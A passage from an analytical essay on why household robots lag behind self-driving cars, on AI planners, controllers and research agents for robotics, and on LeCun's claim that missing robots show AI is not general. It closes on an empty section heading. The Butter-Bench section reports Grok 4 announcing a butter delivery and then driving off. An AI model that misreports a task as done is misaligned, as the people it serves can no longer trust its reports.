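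The opposing view is that Waymo needed mapped service areas and human helpers because its cars lacked general intelligence. A licensed adult can rent a car in an unfamiliar city and drive away without a detailed map. Someone who drove 13,000 miles a year and needed help as often as a Waymo does would have to call for it more than once a week. The Cruise crash also fits this view, since almost any human driver would have understood that the woman might be under the car. Seventeen years after Google began its self-driving project, cars that can drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions, "do not yet exist", as IIHS notes.

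But the boundaries and the requests for help don't depend only on how intelligent the cars are. In August 2026 a California regulator approved a large expansion, and the area in Waymo's reports grew from five counties to 18 without a matching jump in the cars' ability. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Permits, depots and the number of available cars all limit where a service can run. A cautious company may also have its cars ask for help when they would probably have made the right choice anyway, because a short wait is much less serious than a crash.

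Better evidence could separate the two explanations:

- Reasons for each remote request. If most involve unusual scenes, such as a firefighter waving cars across a hose, missing understanding is a large part of the problem. If most are routine confirmations, company caution explains more.
- A controlled change of software. Engineers could put a more general AI model in the same cars, with the same sensors, maps and rules. A sharp fall in requests, or success in unmapped cities, would support the view that intelligence was the limit.
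- A narrow system without the restrictions. If software that could do nothing except drive managed to work almost anywhere without helpers, driving would not need general intelligence even in its unrestricted form.

Until someone publishes such evidence, the history of self-driving cars supports only the conclusion that a physical AI system can reach paying customers without AGI if its maker can restrict the job and still have something worth selling. A taxi that cannot drive in Mumbai is still useful to a passenger crossing Phoenix. More general intelligence might have removed some restrictions sooner.

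Waymo always has remote staff on duty, so it counts as deployed only if "without the developer's staff standing by" means without someone assigned to each car. That seems reasonable when a few people can support a large fleet, but a robot that needs its own operator would still not count as deployed.

### Why household robots may be harder

Matthias Plappert, a roboticist who worked on OpenAI's robot hand, thinks household robots are a harder problem than self-driving cars, partly because the hardware is immature. Waymo could buy a reliable car and add sensors and computers to it, because manufacturers had been improving cars for a century. Nobody can yet buy a robot hand with a comparable record, and the hands in Renault's factory trials broke within days.

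Homes are also more open-ended than roads, and a household robot has many tasks instead of one. Roads have lanes, signs and traffic laws that most people follow, while each family arranges its home differently. A home is easier in one respect, because it is much smaller than a city and the robot can map it once and return to the same rooms every day. But the robot needs more than a map to scrub a pan, and each new chore brings its own rare situations.

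Plappert's other two objections are that a household robot is of little use without autonomy and that training data are scarce. These problems reinforce each other. People can still drive a car whose self-driving software is unfinished, so manufacturers could sell cruise control, then lane keeping, and improve both while customers did the rest of the driving. Those cars could also record how people drive. A humanoid that cannot work by itself is useless unless someone controls it remotely, and the shortage of recordings makes autonomy harder to achieve. 1X plans to sell NEO before it is autonomous by having remote staff do some of its chores, but customers have to accept that a stranger can see inside their homes.

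Plappert concedes that robots have some advantages over cars. Their failures usually do less harm, since a badly folded shirt hurts nobody, while a car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second. A robot can also pause and ask what to do without creating a new hazard, as a car does when it stops in traffic, because a half-folded towel can wait until its owner comes home. If a robot worked two hours a day and needed help once every eight hours of work, roughly the rate for a Waymo at 25 miles an hour, it would ask about every four days, which many families would accept.

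How much these advantages help depends on the chore. Corso thinks home robots must work safely 99.999% of the time, because a single mistake could mean a burner left on or a missed pill. That standard makes sense for cooking or caring for someone, but it is far stricter than a laundry robot needs. Plappert's objections apply fully to a humanoid meant to do everything, but they are weaker for a laundry robot, which has one main task and can use simple grippers on a stable base.

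Waymo's timetable gives a rough idea of how long such a humanoid might take. If Figure's 2026 trial in 30 homes were equivalent to Google's ten routes in 2010, the same ten-year gap would put a public service in 2036. Figure's robot failed 44% of the time, so it may be at an earlier stage than Google's cars were. But its engineers have far better AI tools than Google had in 2010, and their robots can safely make some mistakes that a car cannot. Those tools could greatly shorten the software work, but they would do less to shorten a three-year durability test or the wait for enough injury data.

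## What stronger general AI can and cannot do for robots

Better AI could shorten the wait for household robots, but how much depends partly on how engineers connect it to the robot. There are three main ways. A language model can act as a planner, turning "clear the table" into steps that a separate controller carries out. Engineers can build the controller from a network that has already learned from images and text. Or an AI agent can do an engineer's work by writing the robot's code, designing its rewards or running its training. In 2026, researchers also tested having a general model choose the robot's movements directly.

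### Language models as planners

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Figure's Helix, a language model, the planner, interprets the scene and picks the next step, and a vision-language-action model moves the arms. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the planner separately. The experiments, at the company Andon Labs, used a wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, so dexterity could not affect the score.

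The robot's job was to deliver butter. Sharrock and colleagues divided this into five smaller tasks, such as working out which package contained the butter, and added a sixth that combined them. Each language model tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same tools and without knowing the layout in advance. They succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 40% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved. Another model, Grok 4, announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charging dock six seconds later.

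Google DeepMind's Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini trained to reason about physical settings, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27%), against 12 of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Gemini ER 1.5 may also have started from a smaller model. The result gives no sign that robotics training helped, but it is only weak evidence that the training did harm.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones understand physical tasks much better. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading general models by giving them control of simulated robots. The models scored 86–99% for following instructions and 69–83% for spatial reasoning, but only 39–47% for manipulation, compared with 63–66% for leading controllers trained on robot data. All these scores include partial credit. None of the four could stack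 bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim.

Benjie Holson designed the household tests that Physical Intelligence's robots mostly passed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says of making tea that "Ordering the steps is the easy part", and that picking up the teapot and filling it is much harder. Butter-Bench shows that planning in a home was not so easy for the models of 2025, especially when it involved other people. But a robot that plans better will still fail to make tea if it drops the teapot.

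A planner can still help by noticing when the controller is about to fail. The robot company Galbot tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model released that September. Astra reviewed movements proposed by Physical Intelligence's controller π0.5 on ten simulated two-arm tasks and could accept or replace them. The pair succeeded in 48% of 50 attempts, with Astra supplying only 14% of the movements. Astra alone succeeded in 26%, and π0.5 alone in about 16%, calculated from its published results on the same mix of tasks.

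Galbot mostly chose tasks that π0.5 did badly, which left plenty of room for improvement. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, older models supervising a robot arm made it do worse overall, largely because they overrode good movements. A stronger general model may therefore be worth adding to a robot only once the model's judgment is better than the controller's.

### General models as controllers

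Astra can also control a robot without a learned controller. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra received camera images and chose where each hand should go next, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, while the best of the 40 robot-trained controllers on the public leaderboard scored 19.3%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.9% with the same setup.

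That is a very large improvement for models that nobody had trained specifically for these robots. But Astra also received written descriptions of the tasks and how they were scored, which the other controllers did not. Its average hides big differences between tasks as well:

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 1% |
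| Solve an equation by arranging objects | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding what to do, and worst when the task required precise or coordinated movement. Demonstrations did not help. When Zhang and colleagues showed it one demonstration in images, its success rate fell from 23% to 18%. In a small pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra put a square block on a peg 20% of the time, with or without ten demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots but stopped after its actions damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

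General models struggle to control robots partly because they have trouble locating objects. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that they completed at most 5.5% of simulated kitchen-style tasks when they controlled an arm directly. Giving the models a cursor that showed which object was at a chosen point, and how far away it was, raised the best model's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. That model's grip and speed had not changed, so better vision could bring a real gain without better hardware.

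Speed is a separate problem. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, while the models they tested made one every few seconds. In one of Galbot's walking tests, the simulator paused for each of 250 calls to Astra, which averaged 40 seconds each, so 30 seconds of walking took almost three hours.

A robot arm fixed to a table can wait more easily. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Astra controlled a real arm that placed a block correctly in 19 of 20 attempts, averaging 2.5 minutes per attempt. At that pace, a robot would need 35 minutes to put away 14 toys. A family out for the afternoon might accept the wait, but might not accept the cost of running the model.

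### Pretrained networks as a starting point

On the second route, the controller gets the general model's knowledge before it learns any chores. Holson explains that a network pretrained on text and images already has some idea of what a teapot is and what it means to fill one with water, so the robot's own training data can focus on movement. The controller in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also writes out its reasoning between movements to break a job into steps and detect mistakes.

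Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes. 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 began with random weights and learned first from Index, Figure's dataset of human activity. Its predecessor, Helix 02, had started from a vision-language model. Helix 2.5 still matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data on the chores themselves.

This suggests that a robot can learn to make beds and fold towels in new homes without a chatbot's knowledge if it has enough recordings of people. That fits Physical Intelligence's finding that removing web data from π0.5's training barely affected ordinary cleaning. Figure says in a heading of *Introducing Index* that "Generalization is a Data Problem". If Figure is right, more recordings will help its controllers more than better chatbots will.

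But Figure has not published a comparison between Index alone and Index combined with a vision-language model, so the combination might have done better still. Each version of Helix 2.5 also did only one chore and hardly needed to understand language. A robot given an instruction such as "put away everything except what the baby is using" needs to connect words with objects. Web data helped π0.5 with unfamiliar kinds of objects, and the *π0.5* paper calls this sort of knowledge transfer essential. Figure could also add language later through a separate planner, which would bring back the first route.

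### AI agents as robot engineers

The third route avoids the speed problem, because an AI agent can take hours to write a program that then runs in milliseconds. In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team using its AI model Claude took about half as long as the team without it.

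Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) described a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands.

| Time to complete the four tasks that both human teams finished | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 |
| Team with Claude | 181 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 10 |

The four tasks did not include fetching the ball. Opus 4.7 wrote a program that moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it toward home, but the program could not control the ball well enough to get it there. Both human teams had also failed to automate this step. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded, so the robot was capable of it. In this experiment, AI greatly sped up the software setup but did not solve the physical skill.

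AI agents control robots better when they can build tools first. Ge and colleagues had one agent write tools such as "pick up and place", each of which runs a complete motion. A second agent then chose a tool, used it, and checked the result before choosing again. Across five simulated tasks and four AI models, the success rate rose from 18% with step-by-step control to 53% with tools. Much of the gain came from one task, swapping blocks, because a single tool could complete most of it. Without that task, the success rate still rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

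The feedback mattered as much as the tools. With the same tools, two of the models succeeded 56% of the time when they could decide what to do after each motion, but 24% when the whole program was written in advance. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they did worse as the researchers removed human-designed building blocks.

An agent can also train a controller instead of programming the movements. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes the process. The agent splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions, which score how well the robot is doing. It trains a controller with each one, then revises the reward functions based on the results. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a person set the broad direction and an agent ran most of a project to improve a simulated four-legged robot's walking over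 14 rounds of experiments.

An AI agent can train a network to perform skills that the agent cannot perform directly. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on a simulated soccer match between humanoid robots. When the agents had only ordinary processors and wrote the walking programs by hand, they won none of 20 matches played under realistic limits. With a graphics processor and training software, they won 4 of 20, and all four wins used a trained network.

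The same exam shows how much agents rely on conveniences that a home does not offer. On 391 hard simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 77% of the time when it had full access to the simulator and could restart as often as it liked. With only the robot's sensors, and usually no restarts, it managed 30%. In a separate set of runs, Wang and colleagues added the missing help one piece at a time:

| Help given to GPT-6 Astra | Success rate |
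|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Both | 68% |

Even with perfect knowledge of the room, Astra would therefore still fail more than half of these tasks. Restarting from a saved state helped more, especially on steps that needed precision. A physical robot can often try again after missing a towel, but it can't undo breaking a glass.

### Robotics research on real robots

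An AI that does robotics research would need to experiment on real robots as well as simulated ones. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, set up at Nvidia and two universities, in which AI agents do this. People helped the agents build safety limits, a way to reset the scene and an automatic check for success. The agents then worked alone, reading research papers, editing the training code, testing it on two-armed robots and studying the failures. The robots eventually reached 99% success on tasks such as placing pins in a box and cutting a zip tie.

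The 99% success rate allows up to eight retries. A robot that succeeded in only 40–45% of separate tries could reach 99% with that many retries, although noticing a failure and recovering is a useful skill. People had also solved one of the hardest parts of the problem by making the experiment repeatable. An agent would need a much better reset system to practice cleaning a burnt pan, since something would have to burn the pan again each time.

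Xiao and colleagues also found that success in simulation did not guarantee success on a real robot. Three AI agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed with the real robot, where friction and the block's movements were less predictable.

Going from one robot to eight made the research only about two and a half times as fast. The time for the block task fell from about five hours to two, and the time for the pin task fell from more than 90 minutes to about 40. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading one another's results, and each robot spent more time idle. Better AI could organize the work more efficiently, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

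These agents used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. It is less clear whether they can plan good physical experiments. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* asked agents to work out how to build structures from simulated blocks, and found that they largely lacked the ability to form new hypotheses and test them.

### If an AI matched the best human researchers

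Suppose an AI could do robotics research as well as the best people, and a company could run thousands of copies. It would start with today's robots, factories and laws. Its effect on each condition of deployment might look like this:

| Condition | Work it would shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Learning methods, simulators, labelling of recordings | Trials in homes; building new hands and sensors |
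| Reliability | Tracing failures and designing tests for rare ones | Running enough tasks; waiting for parts to wear out |
| Safety | Hazard analysis and the written safety case | Collecting injury data; decisions by outside assessors |
| Cost | Cheaper designs; software that needs less remote help | Equipping factories; setting up suppliers and repair depots |

The most valuable contribution AI could make to robots' skill would be a method that learns from as little data as people do. AI could also label the mistakes in every recording a company already owns and identify which situations are missing. It could adjust the friction and softness in simulators until they match real trials. But if robots need fingertips that can sense slipping, someone has to make them, put them on robots and find out how long they last.

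To make robots more reliable, thousands of copies of a stronger general AI could study every failure from a robot fleet overnight. They could also design the staged failures that engineers now think of themselves. But failures still have to happen before anyone can study them, unless the simulator is good enough to predict them.

A durability test can be shorter than the product's life. The example robot in the cost calculation works for 2,190 hours over three years, and a test robot running nonstop would reach that total in 91 days. But if a hand failed on day 80, its replacement would need a new 91-day test. Nonstop running also does not fully reproduce three years of battery aging, dust and pet hair.

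Gathering safety evidence is harder to speed up, because much of it has to come from robots already working in people's homes. The AI could reduce the amount needed by designing a light, weak robot. Even if the AI prepared the paperwork in an hour, legal approval would still take as long as the people granting it needed.

Factory capacity would affect how many people could have a robot more than whether anyone could. Even if 1X made the 100,000 robots a year it is aiming for, it would take ten years to supply a million homes, fewer than 1% of US homes. But a few thousand robots would be enough to count as deployment.

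A simple formula shows why the physical work matters so much. If a project needs R years of research and P years of physical work that cannot overlap, and AI makes the research s times as fast, the project takes

R / s + P

A six-year project might consist of four years of research and two of physical work, though that split is a guess. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the project would take 2.4 years. Even infinitely fast research would leave the two years of physical work. AI could also shorten the physical work by planning better trials and choosing designs that need fewer of them, and most of the disagreement about timing is over how much.

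### The case for a short gap

Ilie and colleagues offer the most direct argument that the gap could close quickly, although they do not forecast household robots. They describe a pattern, which they had already observed in cybersecurity, in which AI models first help people, then need help from people, and finally do most of the work themselves. In less than a year, Claude went from being unable to connect to a robot dog by itself to doing so many times faster than people, although Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve its robotics skills. They acknowledge that there may be substantial barriers, but note that AI models learned to build their own software tools and conclude that it would be "unwise to rule out the same trajectory in hardware".

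Astra's results strengthen this argument by showing that a general model can overtake specialized controllers on a broad average within one or two generations. Xiao and colleagues present a way for AI to improve the specialized controllers too, which they describe as a practical and scalable path to advancing robotics automatically.

The argument is even stronger for chores that people can already do by teleoperating a robot, since those need only better control. In a single night, a company could send better control software to every robot it had sold, without building any new hardware. But the robot's body can still limit the result. In Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, even expert operators failed almost one time in five.

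### The case for a long gap

Holson gives the clearest reasons to expect a longer wait. Holson says it takes a long time to get from "it worked in a lab, and I got a video" to a product that people can buy, and that most of that time goes into making the robot reliable. It would take even longer if Holson is right that each step toward generalization takes about ten times as much data. Rodney Brooks's argument about touch is another reason to expect delay, because even a brilliant researcher cannot analyze signals that no sensor has recorded.

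Holson expects home robots to take at least six more years. Before Physical Intelligence passed most of the tests, Holson had expected 15 years or more, so the estimate could easily change again. It also doesn't assume an AI that matches the best researchers. Such an AI might find a method that breaks the tenfold rule, which only describes how current methods behave.

The case for a short gap is stronger for a laundry robot on wheels. Its chores need little force or touch, it can fail without hurting anyone, and a company can test it in a few hundred homes. With an AI researcher this good, a company could plausibly go from starting the project to having paying customers in one to three years. A humanoid that cooks and works around toddlers would need better hands and far more safety evidence, so Holson's six years could be too short even if the AI solved every software problem in the first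 month.

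## Whether the lack of household robots shows that AI is not general

In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun noted that AI could write code and win mathematics Olympiads, then asked, "But where is my domestic robot?" (*AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown*, Brown Daily Herald, 2026). LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, takes the missing robots as evidence that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He has a commercial stake in that claim, since he now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative to large language models. Other people conclude more simply that an AI that cannot load a dishwasher cannot be general.

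### LeCun's argument

In LeCun's talks of 2025 and 2026, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A 10-year-old can do most household chores when first asked, and no robot can.
2. Companies can build suitable robots but cannot make them smart enough.
3. To do an unfamiliar chore, a robot must be able to predict what its actions will do to the physical world.
4. Current AI therefore lacks an understanding of the physical world, and it cannot match human intelligence without one.

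LeCun stated the first premise in *World Models* (2026), a talk at ETH Zürich, where he said that children can do most of a domestic robot's tasks "without actually being trained to do them". At Davos in January 2026, he gave the example of a child who clears the dinner table and fills the dishwasher for the first time, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). He stated the second premise in a January 2025 interview about automated plumbers, where he said that "we can't get them to be smart enough" and that building the robot was not the problem (quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*).

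The third premise is LeCun's case for what he calls a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A robot with a good world model could compare several ways of stacking plates before touching any of them. 김 (2026) reported in *캘블링 MIT 교수 "범용 로봇, 데이터보다 현실 이해·인과 추론 필요"* that Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, also thinks general-purpose robots will need world models, causal reasoning and planning as well as data.

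LeCun does not conclude that AI "is not general", because he thinks human intelligence isn't general either. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. Anyone who does conclude that AI is not general from the lack of household robots has to assume that general intelligence includes understanding the physical world. That assumption is reasonable, and even a definition of AGI that excludes physical work could accept it, since a person can understand how plates stack without being able to lift one.

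The first premise is mostly true, but the comparison understates the child's experience. A 10-year-old who has never loaded a dishwasher has had about 50,000 waking hours to handle objects and watch other people do chores. Robots have also improved. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can do some short tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. LeCun's claim at Davos that no humanoid company had "any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful" looks too strong, because eight months later Figure's robot completed 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. But Figure had trained its robot for each of those chores, and no published test shows a robot clearing a stranger's table and loading the dishwasher the first time someone asks.

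### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation can test the second premise. An experimenter keeps the robot and the chore the same but replaces the software with a person who steers the robot. If the person succeeds where the software failed, the robot's body is good enough for the chore and the main obstacle is control.

By this test, robot bodies have long been good enough for some chores. In 2008 researchers at Stanford filmed their PR1, a wheeled robot with two arms, tidying a living room while a person controlled it. In 2024 another Stanford group released videos of Mobile ALOHA, a robot with simple two-fingered grippers and about $32,000 worth of parts, cooking and cleaning up while a person stood behind it and moved its arms. The videos show that the robots could do the chores at least once, but not how often they failed. Still, for more than a decade after PR1, no software could make such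 a robot tidy an ordinary living room by itself.

Comparisons of people and software controlling the same robot give mixed results. In the Butter-Bench experiments, people steering a robot without arms succeeded at 95% of their tasks, while the best language model of 2025 succeeded at 40%. The robot was clearly adequate for these tasks, so LeCun's premise holds there. The premise looks much weaker for shirt folding with π0.7 on an unfamiliar industrial robot, because the software and expert operators both failed about one time in five, although smarter software might still have done better than either.

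An operator's failure is weaker evidence about what a robot's body can do than an operator's success. The operator usually sees through a few cameras, feels nothing through the robot's fingers and may have to cope with a delayed connection. Software running inside the robot can avoid some of these handicaps. When Physical Intelligence's robot practiced plugging in a network cable, half of its final attempts were faster than any operator's demonstration, so its body could do the task faster than the demonstrations had shown.

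Household robots' bodies seem weakest in speed. 1X's NEO took perhaps 20 times as long as a person would to load three items into a dishwasher. If a person was steering it, as in the other early demonstrations of NEO, the robot was that slow even with all the intelligence the chore required. Better AI could remove the delays caused by the remote connection and the operator's caution, but it could not give the robot faster motors or a sense of touch.

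In LeCun's comparison, the child also has a much better body than the robot. A fairer contest would have the 10-year-old load the dishwasher with NEO's hands, controlling them through a virtual-reality headset. The child would probably know exactly what to do but still drop things.

For tidying and loading dishwashers, then, the second premise is largely right about why robots cannot work alone. But "smart enough" covers several abilities, because an operator recognizes the objects, decides what to do and guides the hands. Engineers could separate these by testing the same robot three ways. Suppose it completes a chore 40% of the time alone, 70% with spoken advice from a person and 90% when a person steers it. Advice then adds 30 percentage points, and skilled control adds another 20. The robot still fails 10% of the time because of problems that even a skilled operator could not prevent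 with that robot and connection.

Existing results suggest that the answer depends on the chore. Physical Intelligence's robot did much better with an air fryer when someone talked it through the steps, so it had mainly been missing a plan. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a written description of how to insert tubes into a simulated rack but failed all 50 attempts, so its problem was more likely the precise movement.

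### Whether clumsy control means poor understanding

A person with severe paralysis cannot load a dishwasher, but nobody would take that as a sign of low intelligence. In 2012, researchers reported that a woman who had lost the use of her limbs to a stroke almost 15 years earlier had steered a robot arm through a sensor implanted in her brain, using it to pick up a bottle of coffee and drink. She already understood how to use a bottle and had lacked only a way to move one.

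The comparison with robots is imperfect because her brain could still plan a reach, while a robot's software has a working connection to its arms and still fumbles. People with severe cerebral palsy are a closer match. Some have never been able to control their hands well, so they could not have learned about the world mainly by handling it, yet many of them have ordinary or high intelligence. A person can therefore understand the physical world without ever having had good motor skills.

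LeCun's own examples also suggest that physical understanding doesn't require the ability to do chores. He often says that AI cannot match a cat's understanding of the physical world, and French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he said it again in July 2026. If a cat has that understanding but can't load a dishwasher, then failure at chores is not enough to show that a robot's software lacks it. LeCun also told the Zürich audience that a two-month-old baby cannot move objects but learns a great deal about them by watching.

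A defender of LeCun could answer that a paralyzed adult can still direct someone else. The adult could tell a helper which plates to rinse, notice a glass too near the edge of the counter and change the plan when the rack was full. An AI could take the same test with a camera and a helper who followed its instructions exactly and did nothing else. Because the AI would not have to move anything itself, a clean kitchen would show that it had the relevant understanding, and poor motor skill could not explain a failure such as a flooded floor.

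The closest existing results partly support each side. The leading general models that Huang and colleagues tested on simulated robots scored much higher on following instructions and spatial reasoning than on manipulation, which is roughly what one would expect from systems that understand more than they can do. But the language models in Butter-Bench had no arms to control and still failed to notice that the person waiting for the butter had moved, so their understanding was also incomplete, at least in 2025. LeCun's description of AI as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), is much stronger than either result supports.

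LeCun has also described a more direct test of physical understanding. Psychologists show babies an impossible event, such as a toy car that leaves a platform and floats. At six months babies barely react, but at ten months they stare in surprise. LeCun's group trained a model called V-JEPA to predict what comes next in a video, then showed it a ball that vanished in flight. The model's prediction error rose sharply. A system could pass this test without having learned how hard to grip a wet plate. But such tests are a better measure of what an AI has learned about objects than the number of household robots.

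### How strong the evidence is

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* lists the absence of domestic robots as part of LeCun's "proof". It is better to treat it as evidence and ask how strong it is. The usual way is to compare how likely the observation would be if AI were general with how likely it would be if AI were not:

odds after the observation = odds before × P(observation | AI is not general) / P(observation | AI is general)

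Here, "odds" means the odds that AI is not general, where being general includes understanding the physical world. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is near 1, the observation barely changes the odds, because it was about equally likely whether or not AI is general. The probabilities in the table are only illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if AI is general | Probability if AI is not general | Likelihood ratio |
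|---|---|---|---|
| No general-purpose household robots on the market | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| A laboratory robot fails at a new chore on first request | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.2 |

Someone who started out 50% confident that AI was not general would become 52% confident after learning about the empty market, or 76% confident after learning about the failed chore instead.

The absence of household robots is weak evidence that AI is not general, because even general AI would not quickly bring them to market. A company that obtained such an AI tomorrow would still have to find durable hands, test the robot around children and set up repair depots. In the earlier cost example, better AI alone still left the robot more expensive than a typical American housekeeper. Any one of these problems could keep household robots off the market.

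A laboratory test removes most of those explanations. Nobody has to buy or insure the robot, and an engineer can stand by to clean up anything it breaks. If the robot still puts the plates away dirty, the software is much more likely to be the cause. Some other explanations remain, such as weak fingers or slow onboard computers, so a general AI still has a 0.3 chance of failing in the example.

The teleoperation test can narrow these down further. If people can easily steer the same robot through the chore, a general AI should fail less often, perhaps with probability 0.15, and the ratio rises to 6.3. If people also fail most of the time, a general AI might fail with probability 0.8, and the ratio falls to 1.2. A failure by a robot that nobody can steer successfully is therefore nearly as uninformative as the lack of household robots on the market.

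How a robot fails also matters. A robot that carries a bowl to the right shelf and then drops it has shown some understanding of the chore. But a better grip would not have helped the Butter-Bench model that announced the butter and drove off seconds later.

How much evidence several failures provide depends on whether they are independent. Ten independent failures with a likelihood ratio of 3.2 each would shift the odds by a factor of about 100,000. But if a robot fails at ten chores because its camera cannot detect glass, the tenth failure adds almost nothing. Similarly, once laboratory results show that no robot can do the chores, the lack of such robots in shops adds almost nothing, because it is what we would expect.

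An empty market would become stronger evidence that AI is not general as time passed. If today's AI were still the best in ten years, and companies had spent the decade trying to build robots with it, the time needed to certify robots and build factories would be a less convincing explanation. The chance of an empty market might then be only 0.2 if that AI were general, which would raise the ratio to about 5. In December 2026 the most capable general models are a few months old, so certification and factory building are still good explanations for the empty market.

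### Learning speed as a mark of generality

LeCun's better argument is about how fast machines learn. He says engineers can build a machine for almost any single task if they spend enough on it, so no list of skills can measure intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn any new task with little training: "Intelligence is the ability to learn to drive in about 20 hours".

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that a definition based on learning makes progress easier to measure, because researchers can test how quickly an AI adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition based on what an AI can do needs an endless list of tasks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that human brains are general because a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory,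 time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

If generality means being able to learn anything eventually, slow learning does not count against it, and household robots may only need more recordings. If it means learning quickly, needing enormous amounts of data is itself a failure of generality. The second meaning is more useful in a home, because no family would put up with years of training, even if the robot could eventually learn everything. The LeRobot project needed about 131 hours of demonstrations to teach a robot to fold T-shirts. At that rate, 50 chores would take 6,550 hours, or more than three years of full-time work by an operator.

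Comparisons of learning speed depend heavily on which experience is counted. LeCun contrasts the teenager's 20 hours of practice with the millions of hours of driving data that car companies hold. Even one million hours is 50,000 times as much. But a 16-year-old has also spent some 80,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Counting those hours reduces the gap to a factor of about 12, even before allowing for what evolution built into the brain. A system that learns slowly can also still become very good. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, though they learned in a way that LeCun considers hopelessly inefficient.

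The same choice affects how we judge robots. Generalist's GEN-1.5 reached an 83% success rate on short tasks with five minutes of data for each. At that rate, 50 chores would take about four hours to teach. That looks fast if we count only the demonstrations, but much less so if we include all the recordings used in pretraining. LeCun's dinner-table example does not count the child's earlier life as learning time, so it seems fair to leave out the robot's pretraining too. Even then, the child can clear the whole table, while GEN-1.5 failed about one time in six on short tasks.

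LeCun also argues from the amount of data involved that text is not enough. He estimates that a large language model trains on nearly all public text, about 20 trillion words or 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so by his estimate the child has taken in about as much data through the eyes.

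The calculation shows that vision supplies a lot of data, but not that intelligence requires it. People born blind miss almost all of those bytes and grow up no less intelligent. A large supply of video also doesn't make a machine learn like a child. Figure's dataset of human activity grows by about 50,000 hours a day, three times what the four-year-old has ever seen, yet Figure's robot still fails more often than it succeeds at picking up all the toys. The child seems to learn more from each hour, which supports LeCun's point about learning speed better than his point about text.

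His own approach has not closed this gap. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times the four-year-old's total, and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the model could then pick up and place objects in two laboratories where nobody had collected training data. That is impressive after so little robot training, but clearing a table is much harder. LeCun told the Zürich audience that nobody yet knows how to make a machine plan at several levels at once, from "catch a plane" down to "stand up". So if the lack of household robots counts against language models, it also counts against world models.

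### LeCun's position after the mathematics of 2026

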